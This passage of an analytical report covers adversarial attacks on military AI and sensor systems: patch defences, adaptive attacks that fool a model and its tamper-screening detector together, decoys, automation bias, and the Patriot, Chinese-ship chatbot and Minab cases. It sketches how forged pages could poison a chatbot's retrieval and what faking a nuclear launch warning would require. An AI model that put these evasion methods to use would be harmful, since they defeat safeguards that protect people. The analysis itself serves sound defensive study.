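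Certificates designed for patches assume a limit on the area an attacker can change, rather than on the total amount of change. One method has the model classify a picture from one narrow vertical band at a time, and each band counts as a vote for a label. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide, each band is 19 pixels wide and a new band starts at every pixel, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 19 − 1 = 68 of the 224 bands. If the winning label is "truck", the patch can at worst switch 68 votes from "truck" to one other label, which reduces the lead by 136. If "truck" leads by more than 136 votes, no patch of that width can change the result.

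This protection causes the model to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, because a band 19 pixels wide may show only part of a wheel. The proof also covers only a single patch up to a maximum size that the developer assumes, so it does not apply to a larger patch or to two patches far apart. From the air, a truck may be less than 50 pixels wide, and a patch that size could cover it completely. No certified defence could then detect the truck.

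### When the attacker responds

Most defences have no proof that they work, and their designers test them against known attacks. A good result may only mean that the defence interferes with those particular attacks.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before the model processes it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient with respect to the original picture is zero, and the standard attack, which uses the gradient to choose its changes, fails. But the model itself is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then make changes large enough to move pixels from one level to the next.

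Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defence resizes each picture at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many sizes, as patch designers do for altitude and lighting. If a second model screens pictures for signs of tampering, the attacker can add that model's loss to the first:

L_total = L_model + λ·L_screen

The attacker then searches for a change that fools both models, with λ setting how much effort goes into fooling the screen. Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, including some that their designers had tested against such attacks. Finding the right attack takes skill and persistence, and a designer has less reason than an opponent to keep trying.

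*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the choice of substitute model also affects how well an attack transfers. A developer who tests a defence with only one substitute may therefore miss weaknesses that another would reveal.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing about it. They scrambled the order of the pixels in each picture before giving it to their CIFAR-10 model, which made attacks much less effective regardless of how much the attacker knew about the model. But scrambling also destroyed the local patterns that convolutional networks depend on, and the model's accuracy fell by 20 per cent. If the scrambling always uses the same order and an attacker learns it, the attacker can train a substitute model on scrambled pictures, use it to compute the changes, and then restore the original pixel order. The RAND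 researchers left the effects of such a discovery to later work.

The RAND researchers' proposal for aerial images is more promising. Because a patch often works only at one scale, the defender could enlarge and shrink each image and run models trained for different scales on the results. If the models disagreed, an analyst would look at the image. This would probably have exposed RAND's patches, which were sensitive to scale, but the researchers report no test of the combined system. An attacker who expected this defence could compute a patch that works across many scales, though it would probably be weaker at each one.

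If attacks are rare, most warnings from any tool that checks for altered inputs will be false, as in the example of five impostors among 100,000 travellers.

### Several sensors and one vote

A printed patch that fools a camera doesn't fool a radar. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard sensor fusion as a strong defence, and its simplest form is a majority vote. Suppose an opponent can fool each of three sensors 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

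3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three sensors each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If a common cause instead fools all three together 8 per cent of the time, and each sensor still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, the majority is wrong in those 8 per cent of cases, plus about 0.1 per cent in which two sensors happen to fail separately. The total error rate is then about 8.1 per cent, hardly better than that of a single sensor.

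Testing each sensor alone can't distinguish these two situations, because every sensor fails 10 per cent of the time in both. The developer has to test all the sensors on the same scenes and count how often they fail together.

Common causes of failure across sensors and models are easy to find. A full-size dummy with a heater and metal reflectors could deceive a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar at once. Two image models built on the same downloaded backbone may share a weakness even if they use different cameras. If several sensors take their position from satellite navigation, one spoofer can make all their reported locations wrong.

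The voting rule also determines which error becomes more likely. If software raises an alert when any one of three independent sensors reports a truck, an opponent must fool all three to hide one, which happens 0.1 per cent of the time in the first example. But if each sensor raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty scenes, the software will raise a false alert on 14 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent under a majority vote. An opponent could exploit the more sensitive rule with decoys that fool just one sensor.

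### The Uber crash of 2018

Sensor fusion can fail even when nobody is attacking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with lidar, radar and a camera hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues analysed the crash using the US National Transportation Safety Board's report.

The car's software gave each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle", and predicted the object's path from its past positions. When the label changed, the software discarded those positions. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the pedestrian's label changed at least six times. If the changes were evenly spaced, the software never had more than about 0.8 seconds of movement from which to predict that she would cross the car's path.

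The camera didn't detect the pedestrian until two seconds before impact. The official report doesn't describe the detection process in detail, but the RAND researchers infer from the sequence of events that the software relied on whichever sensor had just reported something, rather than really fusing data from all of them. They also conclude that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well.

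The more important fault was probably that the software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed. The sensors had registered an object in the road for several seconds, and a sequence of positions would have shown it moving towards the car's lane even if the software never settled on a label. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions. According to the investigators' report, the new version would have prevented the collision.

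Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems likewise keep a running record of objects and match each new detection to it regardless of the label. Otherwise, an opponent might be able to stop the software from tracking a truck without hiding it, by using a pattern that makes its label switch between "truck" and "building". However, a false object that enters the record may remain there after the false signal stops.

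### Secrecy and spare models

Keeping a model's design and training data secret gave only modest protection in RAND's CIFAR-10 test. Zhang and colleagues also considered how a defender could recover from the theft of a model's weights. The defender divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys one. If an attacker steals that model's weights, the defender replaces it with a spare whose weights the attacker does not know.

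The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Under an attack by someone who knew nothing about the model, a network trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy, while three networks trained on a third each kept only 10 to 12. A stolen full model kept 8 per cent, so spares are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate after a theft but 6 to 8 points less accurate if no theft occurs. On these figures, spares are worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The RAND researchers similarly advise using them only when theft is very likely. The calculation assumes that the defender notices the theft immediately, so it overstates the benefit of spares.

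### How quickly a defender can retrain

Retraining often works against attacks the defender has already found. RAND's radar model recovered almost all its lost performance after training on images with reflectors, and the retrained versions of KataGo seldom lost to old attackers. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that more quickly noticed when a device had been defeated, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

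Besides the time needed to update the software, they allow weeks for training personnel, but the time needed to notice the attack can matter more than either. If an opponent introduces a new pattern every T days, and the defender needs D days to notice it and F days to fix the model, the pattern works for this share of the time:

(D + F)/T, up to a maximum of 1

If T is 30 days and F is 5 days, a pattern that the defender notices after 10 days works half the time. If the defender takes 25 days to notice it, the pattern works all the time, and even instant retraining would reduce that only to 83 per cent.

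A hidden truck produces no alert, so a defender may not notice it for months. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that people monitor the software for patterns of failure and regularly check samples of its output. They argue that an opponent won't keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the defender can detect it within days. That is reasonable for a patch that large, but the argument is weaker for a truck, which a crew can repaint in an afternoon.

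The Go results are also a reason not to rely on retraining alone, because new attackers often needed less than a tenth of the computing that had gone into the defended program. The repeatedly retrained KataGo kept its resistance to old attacks, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every earlier round. A military developer who retrains a detector only on the latest camouflage could make it vulnerable to last year's camouflage again.

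### Tests on military vehicles

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded work on these problems for several years. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) produced public tools for testing defences, including a software testbed called Armory. These let researchers run the same attacks against many defences, but a software test can't show how a defence would perform on a moving vehicle in dust and poor light.

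DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) announced a programme on attacks against battlefield AI. It acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so the results might not reflect real operations. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said there was no well-developed way to test how AI systems already on the battlefield would withstand attack.

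The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan of about two years. After four months of preparation, the team was to spend nine months attacking uncrewed ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeat the work with drones. Bastian told the magazine that earlier research had focused too much on the model, whereas an opponent can also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

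DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer environment a model runs in counts as a valid attack. It also limits the programme to models that classify or detect things, and excludes language models. SABER's results will therefore be more useful for judging patches and false sensor signals than for judging prompt injection or forged documents.

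Companies were still joining DARPA's SABER programme in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems and could run into 2028. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any SABER test results.

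## How a false output becomes a military decision

No known defence stops every attack, so some false outputs will reach the people who order strikes. As with impostors at an airport, the harm depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose a detector searches satellite images that contain 10,000 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers (the numbers in this example are invented). It finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. The expected numbers of alerts are:

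- real: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5;
- false: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9.

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alerts, or 8.7 per cent, point to a launcher.

Now the opponent sets out 200 decoys, each of which triggers an alert 80 per cent of the time. That adds 160 false alerts, and the share of alerts that are real falls to:

9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9 + 160) = 3.5%

If the opponent also conceals the launchers well enough to halve the detection rate, the share falls again:

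4.75 / (4.75 + 99.9 + 160) = 1.8%

The last column of the table assumes that staff have time to check only 110 alerts and choose them at random.

| Situation | Alerts | Launchers flagged | Share of alerts that are real | Launchers among the alerts that staff check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% | 9.5 |
| 200 decoys | 269 | 9.5 | 3.5% | 3.9 |
| Decoys and concealment | 265 | 4.75 | 1.8% | 2.0 |

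The decoys don't make the detector any worse at finding launchers, but staff now miss more than half of the launchers because they run out of time to check the alerts. If each alert takes five minutes, checking all of them takes about 22 hours instead of nine. With the decoys in place, concealment lowers the number of alerts only from 269 to 265, so nobody would notice it from the workload.

Staff may also start to ignore alerts when only one in 28 is real. A commander could raise the detector's threshold to get fewer alerts, but a good decoy may score as high as a real launcher. The higher threshold would then filter out sheds, lorries and any launcher under a net, but keep most of the decoys.

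Even with enough time to check everything, reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they confirm 90 per cent of the real launchers, 5 per cent of the ordinary false alerts and half of the decoys. Without decoys, they confirm about 8.6 launchers and 5 ordinary objects, so 63 per cent of the confirmed targets are real. With decoys, they also confirm 80 decoys, and the share falls to 9 per cent. A commander who struck every confirmed target would attack about 85 wrong objects to hit eight or nine launchers. Most of those strikes would waste a missile on a decoy, but the five ordinary objects could be fuel lorries or buses with people inside.

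Whether 63 per cent is good enough depends on the stakes. If a correct strike gains B and a wrong one costs C, striking is worthwhile on average only if the probability p that the target is real satisfies:

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong strike does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, p must exceed 75 per cent. The reviewers in this example would then need better evidence before recommending a strike, even if the opponent had no decoys.

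### When people follow a wrong machine

The calculation assumes that reviewers form their own view of each alert, but automation bias can prevent this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. A decoy can cause the first kind of error, and a hidden launcher can cause the second. People can also reject correct advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

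Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on how people use such advice, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features partly or wholly hidden.

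In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer, while in the other rounds their first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

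Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. People may therefore become more willing to follow AI when they learn a little about it, and more careful as they learn more.

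Confidence also affected how people responded to advice. Those who had got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answer on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got all five right. People followed the AI more often than the human analyst when the adviser was still in training, but less often when the adviser was well tested.

The 23 per cent figure includes people who corrected an error because the advice was right, so it doesn't measure automation bias. The average participant also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, little better than tossing a coin, and someone with so little skill has good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often deference does harm.

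Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

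| Outcome, as a share of these cases | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages include cases where the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Counting only the cases where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the public hardly responded to that description.

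Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but their experiment can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. They also identified 77 per cent of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment for practice scores only partly addresses this difference in skill.

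Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, which somewhat eases concerns about blind trust. But an opponent can also benefit from distrust, because if analysts dismiss correct warnings, some launchers will escape even though the detector found them. Some participants who rejected correct advice may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

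The experiments probably understate automation bias in an operations room. Participants always answered before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who uses Maven usually sees the yellow box first. Participants also identified ten aircraft instead of hundreds, and the experiments could not test errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for military staff, an attacker has the best chance of getting a false report accepted when the detector has been correct for months.

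### One minute to decide

The loss of a British Tornado jet in 2003 shows how a trusted display and a short deadline can together turn a false output into a military decision. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed the jet as it returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

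Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its classifier followed programmed rules instead of learning from examples, but the crew faced the same problem as anyone who has to act on a model's output. As the Tornado began its descent, the system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) coming straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

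The programmed rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. This matters because, if Iraq had few such missiles to fire while many allied aircraft flew home every night, even a small chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile would have made most anti-radiation missile alerts false.

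The battery crew also checked the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system on allied aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. The Tornado didn't answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.

The missing IFF reply added little to the hostile-missile symbol it seemed to confirm, because Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. Other units might have provided better evidence, but the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

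According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered recognising generic threats but not identifying false alarms. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew complied with their rules of engagement, which the inquiry listed as a contributory factor, along with the aircraft's routing and misleading instructions to aircrews.

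Patriots also shot down a US fighter during the invasion, killing its pilot, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. When a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US aircraft, its pilot bombed a radar in response. Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so two of the 11 objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, still judged Patriot's performance a substantial success. In a summary quoted by MIT Technology Review, the panel described the operating procedure as "largely automatic" and said this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure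 to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

When dozens of missiles are arriving, a Patriot crew that stops to investigate each one may die, so the automatic procedure makes sense. But in March 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft in the air, which made the same procedure dangerous. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington research institute, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s wrote that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

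Nobody spoofed Patriot in these incidents, but an opponent could have caused the same result without taking over the system. A false track that met the broad rules while the crew couldn't consult anyone else would have put them in the same position.

### The Chinese ship

The Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen, but in spring 2026 a false conclusion reached US commanders as an ordinary intelligence report, and they nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of it. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes the CNN story in detail.

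US Special Operations Command Pacific had produced some intelligence on a ship's manifest. During the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications or other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders took it as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

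Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind it. They found that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

This was an error, and no attack is known to have caused it. Hindustan Times reported that CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that no information is available on what checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation. Some articles call the mistake a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up the answer, but it may instead have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest.

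The story also rests on CNN's four sources alone, since the many articles about it repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times. "Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. A boarding would very likely have caused a diplomatic crisis, but whether China would have responded with force is unknown.

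If the account is right, an attack could follow the same steps. An opponent who planted a false web page or forged a cargo document would need the chatbot to retrieve it and give it weight. The analyst and the software would then pass the false material along without further action by the opponent. Combining it with secret intelligence would make the conclusion look better supported, and the standard format would remove the signs that it began as a chatbot's answer. The opponent would not need access to any military network but would have to guess which ship an analyst would ask about.

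The check that stopped the operation might have missed a forged manifest, because the forgery could have made the underlying intelligence support the false report. Officials would have needed evidence from a separate source, such as an inspection at an earlier port.

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. Organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform within five months. With so many users, even rare errors will happen regularly. At a hypothetical rate of one user in 10,000 putting an undetected mistake into a formal report, there would be 130 false reports.

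### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg's report on an internal Pentagon investigation put the number of children killed at 123.

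The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public evidence comes mainly from officials who described it to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there for years. An analyst reportedly noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

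The best-supported cause is therefore an outdated record. None of these accounts suggests that Iran or anyone else fed false data to the system, and nobody has reported that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks.

AI's part in the decision is less clear. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and Bloomberg reported that there was no evidence that the company's software was at fault. After the strike came to light, Palantir built new tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

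EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person made the decision, which is compatible with Maven having recommended the site. The inquiry's findings on this point have not been published. Maven could have recommended the site by passing on the old database entry, which would require no judgement by a model.

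If the officials are right about the reliance on Maven, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although the software apparently could not check it at the time. An opponent could exploit the same assumption by getting a false entry into a database, since later users may assume that a person or software has already verified it. Minab is evidence that a false entry can remain uncorrected until a strike, but not that anyone has planted one deliberately.

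### What a human reviewer needs

In the Chinese ship and Patriot cases, the outcome depended more on whether the people making the final decision had time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse than on having a person involved. Officials often answer worries about false outputs by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The Chinese ship best supports that view, because people who examined the evidence stopped the operation. The Patriot crew also made the final decision, but they killed two allies.

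The Patriot crew had a minute to decide. The officials in the ship case had at least enough time to return to the original intelligence, and because a cargo ship moves slowly, waiting another day would probably have done little harm. In the Minab case, officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

A rough calculation shows how quickly review time shrinks. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If a targeting team of 20 people, the size that an Army corps using Maven needed, worked 12-hour shifts on 1,000 targets, they would have:

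20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

That is all the working time for each target, including choosing weapons and preparing orders, so a team that small would have little time to question each one. The figure doesn't describe what happened at Central Command, which may have had far more staff and probably prepared many targets long before the war.

More time helps only if the reviewer can learn something new. In the launcher example, reviewers looked at the same images as the detector and confirmed half of the decoys. A second hour with those images might not help, because a good dummy looks like a launcher to people too. Suppose that the commander instead sends a radar drone over each confirmed target, and that its report supports 95 per cent of the real launchers but only 10 per cent of the decoys and other objects. The confirmed targets would then include:

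- real launchers: 8.55 × 0.95 = 8.1;
- decoys: 80 × 0.1 = 8;
- other objects: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The share of real targets rises from 9 to 49 per cent, though it would rise less if the decoys were also built to fool radar. Since 49 per cent is still below the 75 per cent threshold, the commander would have to look again or hold fire.

Analysts can also form an independent view more easily before they see the machine's answer. An analyst could label a sample of images without the detector's yellow boxes, then compare those labels with the detector's output. This takes longer and would be impractical for every alert, but it could reveal objects that the detector missed, which checking alerts cannot do.

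A reviewer must also be able to reject the system's output. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but their training and doctrine called for early engagement, and the symbol indicated that they were the target. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than an individual's bias. Better operator training wouldn't correct them.

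Giving people more control can also lead to worse decisions. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The West Point cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of the cases where the AI contradicted them, although they could check the answer. Although a rule that people should always override the machine when in doubt would have saved the Tornado, it might not have saved the airliner.

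A human decision-maker is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was no real guidance on how keeping a human involved would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. Human review is most useful for decisions that can wait, such as boarding a ship or striking a building, and armed forces have little excuse for rushing those. It is weakest in self-defence against missiles, where holding fire may be as deadly as firing at the wrong object. Decisions about nuclear warnings have similarly short deadlines and far higher stakes.

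## Nuclear warning and the search for nuclear forces

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. Leaders who want to launch their own missiles before an attack destroys them have only part of the flight time to decide whether a warning is genuine.

Armed forces could use AI for three nuclear tasks, and errors do different damage in each. Software that helps warn of an attack is most dangerous when it produces a false positive, because leaders may respond to missiles that don't exist. When software tracks an opponent's mobile launchers and submarines, a launcher it misses can still fire, and a false detection can waste a warhead or make an ordinary exercise look like preparation for war. Software that advises leaders in a crisis estimates what an opponent intends,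 and its errors are harder to discover because more photographs can't show intentions.

### AI in missile warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people judge whether they are a threat. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other proposals are to compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or to look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

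If these tools work, they will make an accidental war less likely. But a filter that discards false tracks can also discard a real one, so a country planning a surprise attack would want its missiles to resemble whatever the filter rejects. Comparing a launch with past launches has a similar weakness, because a new type of missile is an out-of-distribution input. Agahi adds that even a correct detection doesn't show whether a launch is a threat, because that depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

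In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 interview in War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that, for now, the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, such as using AI to protect command networks from intruders.

### Three false alarms

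No AI system is known to have caused a nuclear alarm, so the best evidence on how people handle one comes from alarms caused by older technology. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike under way. A test simulation of an attack had entered the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that they had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm.

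On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different headquarters saw different numbers, and the sensors had detected no missiles. A failed chip in a communications device had inserted other digits where routine messages should have had zeros. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

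On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or contradict the satellite. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds resembled the heat of rocket engines.

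None of these alarms was caused by a spoofing attack, and none involved a machine-learning model. Officers stopped the 1979 alarm by checking the sensors, and they recognised the 1980 alarm as false because its numbers were inconsistent. Petrov had less evidence, and his reasoning would be a poor defence against deliberate deception, because someone faking an attack could fake a large one. The political situation also mattered. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, warn that during a crisis an alarm like the Soviet one might lead officials to retaliate against an attack that never happened.

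### What an attacker would have to fake

The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, an approach called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect echoes from the missile itself, but only after it rises above their horizon. For a missile at altitude h, the greatest distance along the ground at which a radar can detect it is:

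d = R·arccos(R/(R + h))

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. A radar can detect a missile at an altitude of 100 km from about 1,100 km away, and one at 1,000 km from about 3,400 km away. A missile launched from the middle of another continent therefore has to climb for several minutes before a radar can confirm the satellite warning, and until then officers have only the satellite data.

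Waiting for the radar makes false alarms much rarer if the two sensors fail independently. Suppose each produces λ = 1 false alarm a year, lasting τ = 10 minutes. The expected number of times a year that the alarms overlap is:

2λ²τ = 2 × 1² × 10/525,600 ≈ 0.00004

In an example with invented false-alarm rates, two independent sensors would falsely report an attack at the same time about once in 26,000 years. But if both sensors' reports pass through one computer that generates false reports of an attack once in ten years, the system will produce a confirmed false attack that often, however good the sensors are. The 1979 alarm started in a shared part of the system like this, after the sensor data had been combined.

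To defeat this arrangement from outside, an attacker would have to show the satellites heat sources with the brightness, location and duration of real launches, and send the radars false echoes that match the paths and timing expected from the satellite data. Deceiving one radar is an established technique, but deceiving several radars and a satellite with consistent signals is much harder. An intruder who could alter the combined data would not need to deceive the sensors, although officers could still expose the fraud by calling the sensor sites over separate lines. AI adds a danger if it becomes the only way people see the sensors' reports.

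Requiring satellites and radars to agree also makes a real attack easier to hide, because the attacker then has to blind only one of them. People therefore need to see any disagreement between the sensors instead of a single combined score.

A third party might want to provoke a war between two nuclear powers, which strategists call a catalytic war. It would have to fake an attack that appeared to come from one of them and keep up the deception until the other responded. Firing a real missile from an unidentified submarine could be simpler. Satellites and radars would correctly confirm each other's detections, but neither could show who had ordered the launch. However, a single missile would look nothing like an attempt to destroy the target country's nuclear forces, so its leaders would have a reason to wait.

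A third party could also try to deceive people instead of sensors. *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*, from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, warns that fake videos planted in a crisis could have disastrous consequences. A forged announcement of war could make officers more willing to believe that a doubtful radar echo is real.

### Finding launchers that move

Geist and Lohn base their analysis on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security considered how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. They examine two cases: tracking mobile missile launchers and using AI as an adviser.

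Nuclear powers put missiles on lorries, trains and submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. The idea of using AI to find these missiles is older than modern neural networks. In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers.

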